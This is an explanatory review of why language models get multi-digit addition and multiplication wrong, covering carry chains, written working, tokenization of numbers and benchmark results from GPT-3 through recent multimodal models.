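# Why language models get multi-digit arithmetic wrong, and what fixed it

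## What happens when a language model is asked to add or multiply?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing, mostly to predict what comes next, and its skill at arithmetic is largely a by-product. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got worse quickly as the numbers grew. Later models can handle longer numbers, but they also get worse as the numbers grow. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 sums of up to 100 digits. The accuracy of all six fell well below 100% as the numbers lengthened, even though models from Google and OpenAI had by then won medals at international mathematics competitions. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better.

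The errors drew attention because a pocket calculator never makes them. People also took them as evidence about what language models could ever become.

### Tokens, and a fixed amount of computation for each

A language model reads text as tokens rather than characters. A fixed rule, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units. A common word is usually one token, while a number may be one or several. Loeber's *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic* gives the example of 483,647, which could become seven tokens (six digits and a comma) or only two, "483," and "647". *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares models that also split their answers differently. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write the result of 147 + 255 as three tokens, 4, 0 and 2, while Llama-3-8B writes 402 as a single token. The way a tokenizer splits numbers itself causes some errors.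 The examples below assume one digit per token because that makes the mechanism easiest to follow.

To answer a question, the model computes one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. Each run goes through the same number of layers, whatever the question. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), so it uses 96 layers to answer 2 + 2 and the same 96 to produce the first digit of a forty-digit sum. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this is at least part of why models struggle with long calculations, since they cannot do more computation on a harder problem before they start to answer.

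A longer question gets more computation in total, because each layer works on every token at the same time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider and never deeper. The number of steps that can build on one another stays fixed, and the model can add to it only by writing a token and reading it back in.

A fixed stack of layers restricts how a model can arrange the work of adding long numbers, but it doesn't make the addition impossible. Carries do not have to be computed one after another. Computer hardware has long included adding circuits that compute several at the same time. Bie and colleagues also grant that basic arithmetic is generally among the tasks that current architectures can solve exactly. This does not establish whether training will find a suitable arrangement.

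### A carry that crosses the whole sum

The school method of adding two numbers, such as 4,738 + 2,265, starts from the units and moves left. The amount passed from each column to the next is called the carry. It is 1 when the column's total is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
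| Tens | 3 + 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,003. A language model that answers in the ordinary way writes the 7 first, whereas a person working on paper writes it last, after working out the carry from the hundreds.

The thousands digits alone add up to 6. The answer begins with 7 only because the units produce a carry and the two columns in between each sum to 9, which is too small to produce a carry but large enough to pass one along. Changing the last digit of the question, so that 2,265 becomes 2,261, removes the carry and changes every digit of the answer, which becomes 6,999.

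Whether a column sends out a carry depends on the columns to its right only when its own digits sum to 9. A column that sums to 8 or less absorbs any incoming carry, and one that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry out. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer out of order, therefore measures the length of a carry chain by the longest unbroken run of columns that sum to 9. In 4,738 + 2,265 the run is two. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) uses a longer one, 555555555 + 444444448, where a carry from the units passes through eight such columns and adds a tenth digit to the answer.

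Most sums don't involve long carry chains. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so the leading digit usually doesn't depend on anything beyond the next column. A model can therefore get a good average score on short sums even if it handles long carry chains badly.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) present two lemmas about the order in which a sum's digits are written. A procedure that starts with the leading digit needs access to every digit of both numbers before it writes anything. A procedure that starts with the units needs only two digits and a carry at each position. They then trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on sums of numbers with up to three digits. The model had about 10.6 million parameters. With answers in the usual order, its accuracy stalled at slightly over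 85%, even after 10,000 examples. With the answers reversed, it learned to add perfectly from roughly 2,500. The reversed examples also had a marker symbol at each end, so the order of the digits wasn't the only difference, but it is the obvious explanation for a gap that large.

### Why multiplication is harder

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers need about n × n digit products, which must then be added up. Multiplying 4,738 by 2,265 takes 16 products, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 400. Adding two twenty-digit numbers involves only 20 columns.

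Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set the calculation out by columns. The digits of the two factors are aᵢ and bⱼ, numbered from the right starting at 0. The total for column k is the sum of every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column on the left.

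In 4,738 × 2,265 = 10,731,570, the units column has one product, 8 × 5 = 40. The fourth column from the right has four products, 4 × 5, 7 × 6, 3 × 2 and 8 × 2, which add up to 84. Adding the carry of 7 from the previous column gives 91, so the digit in the answer is 1 and the next carry is 9. When two numbers are added, the carry is always 0 or 1, but in multiplication its possible size grows with the number of products in the column. The middle columns have the most products and also depend on every column to their right. When Bai and colleagues trained a small model on four-digit by four-digit problems in the standard way, it never learned most of the middle digits.

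Some researchers describe the difficulty as long-range dependency, meaning that a single digit of the answer depends on many digits scattered across the question. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that this dependency is inherent to multiplication. Each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry, so on this view the long distances come from how the model lays out the calculation.

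The two positions can be reconciled. Each step is local as long as the earlier results are available to the next step. A schoolchild writes those results on squared paper, but a model that has to begin its answer immediately can't write them down first.

### With working, without it, and with a calculator

Writing out the working gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate results. Nye and colleagues trained models to write a "scratchpad" before the answer, using the steps of ordinary long addition. For 29 + 57, the text first records that 9 + 7 gives a 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives an 8 with a carry of 0, and then the result, 86. The carry is now a token in the text, which the model uses when it computes the next column. The model also runs through its layers again for each token it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li,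 Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that written steps let a transformer carry out serial computation that it otherwise can't, especially when it has few layers. For multiplication, the working can keep a running total. The training text that Bai and colleagues use for 12 × 34 has 48 (from 12 × 4), then 360 (from 12 × 30), then their sum, 408.

A language model's arithmetic score means little unless the reader knows which of three methods the model used. In a direct answer, the model writes the result with no working and no tool. With written working, also called a chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps first. In tool use, it passes the calculation to a calculator or a program and copies back the result.

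The wording of the question can push a model towards one condition or another. Bie and colleagues used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The test prompts in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) cover two of the conditions. One asks for the final answer to a nine-digit sum. Another gives the model two ten-digit numbers and asks it to write out these steps: split each number into digits, reverse the lists, pair them up, handle the carries, and reverse the result.

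The prompt alone does not always show how a model reached its answer. Developers now train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for correct results), to produce long working before they answer, and users may not see all of it. An instruction to write just the answer applies only to the visible reply. Tool use can be equally hard to see, and Bai and colleagues caution that some recent commercial models that get long multiplications right may be relying on tools.

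Training a model on sums is different from showing it some in a prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it computes. Nye and colleagues took existing models and trained them further, which is called fine-tuning, on 100,000 additions. Prompting with examples leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts some solved problems before the new one, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" with the answer 124, and the model continues the pattern. The GPT-3 researchers called this "few-shot" prompting and typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples; "zero-shot" means an instruction with no examples. A result about a small network trained only on additions may not hold for a general-purpose model that is given an addition in conversation.

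### Scoring, and how small errors add up

Arithmetic is convenient to study, as Loeber points out, because anyone can check the answers and researchers can make the problems as long as they like. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. An answer of 6,003 to the sum above has one wrong digit and scores zero, the same as an answer of 12. *The Confidence Shortcut* checks all 33 positions of each answer, including any leading zeros.

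Exact-match scoring requires every digit to be correct, but it can allow for differences in format. Bie and colleagues removed commas before scoring and accepted a reply that contained several numbers as long as one of them was correct, so strict formatting rules don't explain the low scores in their study.

All-or-nothing scoring matters because long calculations have many places to go wrong. Suppose that a calculation has n steps, and that each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

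(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 15, this comes to about 86%, so a model that is right 99 times out of 100 at each step would still fail about one such problem in seven. Accuracy falls faster in multiplication as the numbers get longer, because the number of steps grows roughly with the square of their length.

Bie and colleagues apply the formula to the columns of an addition where the carry is a close call, and they associate it with a 2023 post about language models in general by Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of them. The formula assumes that steps fail independently of one another and that a wrong step stays wrong, which may not be true of a real model. A model that writes out its working has a chance to correct a mistake, and if it does, the formula's estimate is too pessimistic.

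## How often did GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 get sums wrong?

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on arithmetic because they wanted tasks that call for calculation on the spot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports ten such tests, each with 2,000 random problems. GPT-3 gave direct answers to few-shot prompts, and these are its exact-match scores for addition and subtraction:

| Size of each number | Addition | Subtraction |
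|---|---|---|
| Up to two digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Up to three digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Up to four digits | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| Up to five digits | 9.3% | 9.9% |

In the original text, the last two rows are 25–26% and 9–10%. The exact figures appear in *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (Muffo, Cocco and Bertino, 2023), which reused OpenAI's test problems. GPT-3 scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication and 21.3% on problems like 9 × (7 + 5).

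Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy fell to 76.9% on two-digit addition and 4% on four-digit addition. Size made a much bigger difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the next largest model OpenAI trained for the paper, with 13 billion, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and got less than 10% on each of the other tasks.

GPT-3's accuracy fell faster on longer sums than a constant error rate per column would predict. If errors in each column were independent and equally likely, its 80.2% score on three-digit sums would imply an error rate of about 7% per column. The same rate would give roughly 74% on four-digit sums and 69% on five-digit ones, but GPT-3 scored about 25% and 9%. So either longer numbers made each column harder, or the model wasn't working column by column. The tokenizer may be one cause, because it did not split numbers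 into single digits.

### Remembering or calculating?

GPT-3's training data was so large that it might have contained some of the test sums. The OpenAI researchers searched it for each of their three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, too few for copying whole sums from memory to explain a score of 80%.

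The search is weaker evidence about the perfect score on two-digit addition. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, compared with a million below 1,000, so a model could plausibly have seen most of the two-digit sums. But there are just as few two-digit multiplication problems, and GPT-3 got less than a third of those right.

The researchers also found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This is suggestive, but a model that guessed from similar sums it had seen would also produce answers with one digit slightly off.

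In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) argued that searching the training text for whole sums was the wrong check. They studied three smaller models from the research group EleutherAI, which were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, and counted how often each number occurred in it. They then asked the models to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. They compared accuracy when the first number was among the most common tenth with accuracy when it was among the least common tenth.

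With two solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, averaged 35.9% accuracy on multiplication, but it scored 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition it averaged 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

A general multiplication procedure should be as accurate on rare numbers as on common ones. However, common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than memory. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the errors, and they acknowledge that other factors may contribute. Their result still weakens the inference from OpenAI's search, because a model can rely on its training text without having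 seen the exact sum.

Changing the format of the sums gives similar evidence. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. The model could add numbers in the usual format, but it failed on the same sums when the researchers put a separator between the digits, even with three solved examples in the prompt. Separators change the tokens as well as the appearance, but separate digits should suit a model that adds column by column.

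Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10, with 1,000 sums for each base. In base 9 the highest digit is 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten, and 36 + 47 is 84 instead of 83. The procedure is otherwise the same, so someone who understands why carrying works needs to change only the point at which it happens.

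| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Asked to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Steps, with 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Naming the next number (a check) | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The last row comes from a separate test of whether GPT-4 understood the notation. It mostly did, so confusion about what "base 9" means can't explain a score of 23.4%. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary base 10. Wu and colleagues think it had probably seen bases 8 and 16 more often.

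The comparison isn't perfectly even because the researchers filtered only the problems in unusual bases. They kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, which removed many of the easy sums without carries. But GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right, with and without carries, so the filter can't explain much of the difference. A person would probably also make mistakes in base 9 at first. Wu and colleagues expect that people would answer correctly with enough time, and they suggest that the worked examples gave GPT-4 something like extra time.

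Those examples raised base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, which is hard to explain by recitation alone. The paper's conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist seems right for GPT-4 in 2023, since part of its skill at addition carried over to an unfamiliar base but a large part did not.

### Right at both ends, wrong in the middle

In February 2023 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, to multiply 866,739,766 by 745,762,645. Computational Complexity's *Why Can't Little Chatty Do Math?* (2023) gives the reply and the true product:

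| | |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 647,733,560,997,969,470 |
| Correct | 646,382,140,418,841,070 |

ChatGPT's answer has the right length, and its first two and last two digits are correct. Of the fourteen digits in between, one is correct, which is about as many as random guessing would get right.

The last two digits are easy because they depend only on the last two digits of each factor, 66 and 45, and take only three small products to work out. The units column has one product, 6 × 5 = 30, so the answer ends in 0 with a carry of 3. The tens column has two products, 6 × 5 and 6 × 4, which add up to 57 with the carry, so the next digit is 7.

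The first digits of the product depend on every digit of the factors, but only weakly on the later ones. Rounding the factors to three figures gives 867 × 746 = 646,782, which has the correct first three digits, and the same kind of estimate gives the length of the answer. ChatGPT's reply looked exact but was about 0.2% too high, a larger error than this rounding would have produced.

The middle digits have no such shortcut. A single column there can contain up to nine products, and an error in any of them, or in the incoming carry, can change the digit. A rough estimate of the answer's size doesn't help determine that digit.

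ChatGPT did better when Fortnow gave it an addition, getting one digit wrong (the correct sum was 1,612,502,411). He suggested that working out the carries in advance takes tricks that are probably hard for a network to learn. His post first said that multiplication wasn't known to be in TC0, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve and that roughly corresponds to neural networks. He corrected this after readers pointed him to a 2002 proof that multiplication is in TC0. A fixed number of layers is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

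Fortnow then had ChatGPT write a program to do the multiplication. ChatGPT gave its earlier, wrong answer as the program's expected output. When Fortnow ran the program, it printed the right answer.

### Thirteen models on the same problems

One product shows what an error looks like but not how common such errors were. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, put together 401 expressions, ranging from single-digit sums to logarithms, and compared thirteen models on them. They chose the best prompt for each model, so the scores are somewhat flattering. These are the results for the top five:

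| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | All 401 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 67% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 97% | 65% | 74% |
| InstructGPT | 83% | 59% | 57% |
| Galactica (120 billion parameters) | 69% | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 51% | 48% | 35% |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Meta made Galactica, and EleutherAI made GPT-NeoX. The weakest models in the comparison, T0++ and Flan-T5, scored 4% overall.

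GPT-4's 67% on multiplication is an average over three groups of 25 problems. It received full marks for whole numbers up to 100 and for decimals up to 10, but both it and ChatGPT got every problem wrong with whole numbers up to 100,000. For 71,786 × 21,638, ChatGPT gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468. As in Fortnow's example, the first and last few digits are right and most of the middle ones are wrong. Yuan and colleagues took these near misses as proof that ChatGPT was not secretly using a calculator, which is a reasonable inference because a calculator would have got every digit right.

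Addition had improved a great deal by comparison. One group of problems consisted of 25 additions and subtractions with numbers up to a trillion. The published percentages fit 24 correct answers for GPT-4 and 20 for ChatGPT, whereas GPT-3 had got fewer than one in ten right with five-digit numbers. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, though a sample of 25 problems gives only a rough measure of it.

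The comparison between GPT-4 and ChatGPT has two weaknesses. First, because OpenAI limited the number of requests to GPT-4, the researchers tested it only on the groups of problems in which ChatGPT had made mistakes. Second, they let the models write as much as they liked and scored the last number in the reply. On long expressions with brackets, GPT-4 always worked step by step and scored 96%, while ChatGPT sometimes answered immediately, usually wrongly, and scored 68%. Some of GPT-4's lead on these problems came from writing out its working more consistently, and the test doesn't measure how the two compare on direct answers.

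### The same sum, asked differently

John Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* starts with a list of dollar amounts he had pasted into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's total looked plausible but was off by 0.3%. He then tested GPT-4 on sequences of 2 to 24 numbers, using 20 samples for each length and asking for only the answer.

GPT-4 multiplied two numbers below 100 correctly 95% of the time, three numbers 30% of the time and four numbers 5% of the time. With five or more it was never right. Addition stayed accurate with many more numbers, and accuracy was higher when the question said "sum of" instead of using plus signs. Akyürek and Akyürek had also found that a plus sign gave worse results than the word "plus" on seven-digit sums.

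Loeber also had GPT-4 add numbers between 812,300 and 812,400. It got every sum of two or three numbers right. With 24 numbers, the answers fell into two clusters, one off by about 0.2% and the other too low by about 16.67%. He took this as a sign that the model had two ways of handling the problem. The second error may have a simpler explanation, since leaving out four of 24 nearly equal numbers would make the total about one sixth too low.

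His most useful experiment used sums of only two numbers, but larger ones. GPT-4 got 70% right in a small first sample. In several of the wrong answers, the thousands digit was one too low, as it would be if GPT-4 had failed to carry the one from the hundreds.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. When Loeber next set the temperature to zero, GPT-4 got 93.5% of 400 sums right. In another run of 400, a more forceful prompt that told GPT-4 to use its best technique raised accuracy to 97.5%.

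The first improvement was measured on a small sample, so its size is uncertain. The second was 16 fewer errors in 400, which is probably more than luck. Neither involved a change to the model's weights. When the program picks digits at random, it sometimes picks a wrong one even though the model gives the right one a higher probability, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Some of the errors that users saw in 2023 therefore came from sampling, and a published accuracy for "GPT-4" depended partly on the settings and the wording of the prompt.

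### What the early record left open

By this point it was hard to maintain either that the models only looked up sums they had seen or that they had learned a procedure for addition that works for any numbers in any notation. Many explanations between these two were still possible. In the comments on Fortnow's post, one reader dismissed language models as "random word salad generators", while another pointed to a small transformer that had learned a real method for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Loeber thought that if GPT-4 could do any exact reasoning, later models should be able to do more.

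The cause of the errors was also unclear, but model size alone did not explain them, at least for addition. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest version of its predecessor, GPT-2. Muffo and colleagues trained that small model to write numbers out as units, tens, hundreds and so on before adding them, and it solved 72.85% of OpenAI's five-digit additions. The same model, trained on the same sums without this step, solved none. The comparison with GPT-3 is not like for like, because the successful model had both special training and written working. When the researchers showed GPT-3 four examples of the same layout, without any training, its score on two-digit addition dropped to 3% on a sample of 100 problems.

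OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, design or training data, so nobody outside the company could do the count for GPT-4 that Razeghi and colleagues had done for GPT-J. To separate the effects of tokens, training and architecture, researchers needed models they could inspect or train themselves.

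## How does splitting numbers into tokens cause errors?

Tokenization was the easiest of the suspected causes to test without access to a model's internals. Typing a number differently, for instance with commas, changes how the tokenizer splits it, even in a closed model like GPT-4.

### Three ways to cut a number

GPT-2 and GPT-3 used byte-pair encoding, which builds its list of tokens from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, adds the most common adjacent pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list is full. The method suits English words, but with numbers it gives tokens to whichever strings of digits happened to be common in the sample.

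In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) looked up every three-digit string in GPT-3's token vocabulary and found gaps with no clear pattern. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 has none. The tokenizer therefore split four-digit numbers in different places, as 12|34, 1|234 or 1|23|4, and kept some whole. As a result, the number of tokens was not a reliable guide to a number's length.

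Other developers removed the irregularity by giving every digit its own token. Google did this for PaLM and Gemma, Meta for Llama 1 and 2, and Mistral for its early models.

OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits a long number into groups of three from the left, and any remaining digits form a shorter token at the end. Meta switched to groups of up to three digits for Llama 3. A twelve-digit number then takes four tokens, rather than twelve with one token per digit, and Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI wanted this compression. But the model has more to learn, since there are a million pairs of three-digit groups to add and only 100 pairs of single digits.

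Both regular schemes are still in use. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's latest open models and the newer Llama versions have tokens of up to three digits. It is harder to tell which scheme closed models use. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 still used plain byte-pair encoding in 2023. Bie and colleagues found GPT-5 more accurate on numbers whose length is divisible by three, so it probably uses groups of three.

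### When the groups don't line up

Cutting from the left causes trouble when the answer has more digits than the numbers being added. In 5555555 + 6666666 = 12222221, two seven-digit numbers give an eight-digit answer, and the tokens are:

| Cut from the left | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 555 | 555 | 5 |
| Second number | 666 | 666 | 6 |
| Answer | 122 | 222 | 21 |

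The first tokens of the two numbers stand for 5,550,000 and 6,660,000, but the first token of the answer stands for 12,200,000. Adding 555 and 666 gives 1,221, or 1,222 with the carry from the right. The model has to write 122 as its first token and keep the final 2 for the start of the next one. That token's other two digits come from the second tokens of the two numbers. Every answer token after the first mixes columns from two tokens of each number.

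Cutting from the right removes the problem:

| Cut from the right | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 555 | 555 |
| Second number | 6 | 666 | 666 |
| Answer | 12 | 222 | 221 |

The last tokens give 555 + 666 = 1,221, which is the token 221 and a carry of 1. The middle tokens give 555 + 666 + 1 = 1,222, which is the token 222 and another carry of 1. The first tokens give 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. This is ordinary school addition, except that each column goes up to 999 instead of 9.

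Splitting numbers into tokens from the left keeps the columns aligned when the answer is as long as both numbers. In 1234567 + 2345678 = 3580245, the first tokens are 123, 234 and 358, and they cover the same columns. A carry from the leading digits would make the answer one digit longer and shift its tokens out of alignment, so the right way to combine the tokens depends on whether that carry occurs.

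### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse used commas to control how numbers were split. No token in the vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so typing 8,302,080 forces the digits into the groups 8, 302 and 080. They gave the March 2023 version of each model 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. They included eight solved examples in each prompt and set the temperature to zero.

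| Direct answers | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

For GPT-3.5 this is a drop from 22 wrong answers to 2, and for GPT-4 from 14 to 1.

The models' familiarity with commas in long numbers probably doesn't explain the gain, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and even hash signs (as in 8#302#080) worked about as well in the same places. The extra computation that comes with the added tokens doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers tested this by putting separators into numbers grouped from the left and, in a separate test, adding spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change raised accuracy, and the misplaced separators often lowered it.

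A further test used another 1,300 sums to find where GPT-3.5's errors fell, with 100 sums for each possible combination of lengths, from seven to nine digits, for the two numbers and their answer. When the answer was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right if the numbers were written without commas. Almost all the wrong answers had the right length, and all of these had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. Later digits were sometimes wrong as well.

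The worked example above predicts errors at the fourth digit, which is the first digit of the answer's second token but lines up with a digit in the first token of the longer number (or of both numbers, if they are equally long). The wrong digits were off by varying amounts, with only a slight preference for being off by one. Singh and Strouse read the pattern as a sign of some underlying algorithm rather than a loose match with similar sums seen in training. That seems right about the position of the error, but the digit that GPT-3.5 put there looks closer to a guess.

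Misalignment can't be the whole explanation, though. In 900 of the 1,300 sums, the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers being added, and GPT-3.5 got only 56 of these wrong when the numbers were written without commas. In 600 of the 900, the two numbers had different lengths, so cutting from the left misaligned their tokens. GPT-3.5 could apparently handle misalignment between the two numbers, but not an answer longer than both.

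The number of carries made no clear difference. With or without commas, most of the remaining errors were off by one, and nearly all of those were in the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from the next group of digits, which the model hasn't written yet.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 convert the format itself. Their solved examples stated each addition problem without commas, repeated it with commas, and then answered it. This repetition is a minimal form of written working. With enough examples, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the problem had commas from the start. Answering with commas but without repeating the problem helped much less.

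In the opposite test, GPT-3.5 received sums with commas and examples with comma-free answers. After one example, it followed the requested format 13.3% of the time and otherwise kept the commas. After eight examples, it followed the format 98.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap between the two groupings was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a bad grouping, but this is a guess because OpenAI hasn't said what changed between these versions.

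With an open model, researchers can change the tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with Llama-3.1-8B, which normally groups digits from the left. They gave it 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining, even though the model had learned from numbers grouped from the left. This is cleaner evidence than the comma experiment because the text of the questions stayed the same. Even with the better grouping, the model still got about 30% of the problems wrong.

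Neither experiment shows which scheme is best for a model trained with it from the start. To test that, Singh and Strouse would want to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the number tokens, but they consider this too expensive for a university. A fair comparison is also difficult because, if every model trains on the same number of tokens, the one with three-digit groups sees more text.

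In a smaller version of the experiment, *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared tokenizers with one, two and three digits per token. The single-digit models did best, by a large margin on problems unlike those in training. The gap was narrower for larger models, but two- and three-digit tokens never did better than single digits.

### An older suspicion

Since GPT-3 came out, people had suspected that its encoding caused errors. In *GPT 3*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reported on experiments from June 2020 and argued that byte-pair encoding "unnecessarily damages" the model's performance on various tasks. If so, a low score on a task that depends on individual characters reflects the encoding as well as the model, and GPT-3 could have had abilities that its tests didn't show.

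The comma results support this for GPT-3.5. The evidence is weaker for the simplest version of the argument, that separating the digits should bring out the hidden skill. Akyürek and Akyürek had tried separators on a version of GPT-3, and the model failed on sums it could do without them.

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on addition problems, with the numbers written in different ways. They used 1,000 additions at a time and increased the maximum length of the numbers step by step.

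| How 832 was written | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | Zero from five digits on |
| 8 3 2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, then fails by 20 |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

In the first format, the tokenizer might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, so T5 had to learn from very few examples which place values each token covered. Separating the digits fixed that, but the model still had to count the digits to the right of an 8 to distinguish eight hundred from eight million, which gets harder as numbers grow.

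The last format writes the place value next to each digit, with 10e2 for the hundreds, 10e1 for the tens and 10e0 for the units. With these markers, T5 learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits. The layout of units, tens and hundreds that Muffo and colleagues later taught to GPT-2 gives the same information.

In an appendix, however, T5 reached at least 97% accuracy with every format when it had enough training examples. So a bad format mainly meant that T5 needed many more examples. Whatever the format, T5 did not learn to add numbers longer than those it had trained on.

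### Errors that remain with better tokens

Models that read one digit at a time do better at addition but still fail, which suggests that tokens are not the main cause of the errors. In *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a project page by the researcher Zhang, Qwen2.5-14B breaks down at about 17 digits even though it reads every digit separately. Zhang concludes that single-digit tokens are probably necessary for long numbers but not sufficient without the right training. The claim that they are necessary is less secure, because the models without digit tokens in this comparison, such as OPT and Pythia, had not been trained to follow instructions and failed partly because they didn't recognise the prompt as a question.

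Many current models accept images and some accept sound, so a question can be asked without number tokens. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) presented the same multiplications as numerals, number words, images of either, and speech. In separate checks, the models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form.

"Arithmetic load" measures how difficult a problem is. It is the total number of digits in the problem multiplied by how many of those digits aren't zero. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100. The table gives the load at which each model's estimated accuracy falls to 50%, so higher is better.

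| Model | Numerals | Words | Image of numerals | Image of words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 61 | not tested |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 51 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 74 | not tested |

The form of the question made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL, but Grok had much more trouble with images of words. Whatever the form, these models mostly failed at loads that correspond to four or five digits in each number.

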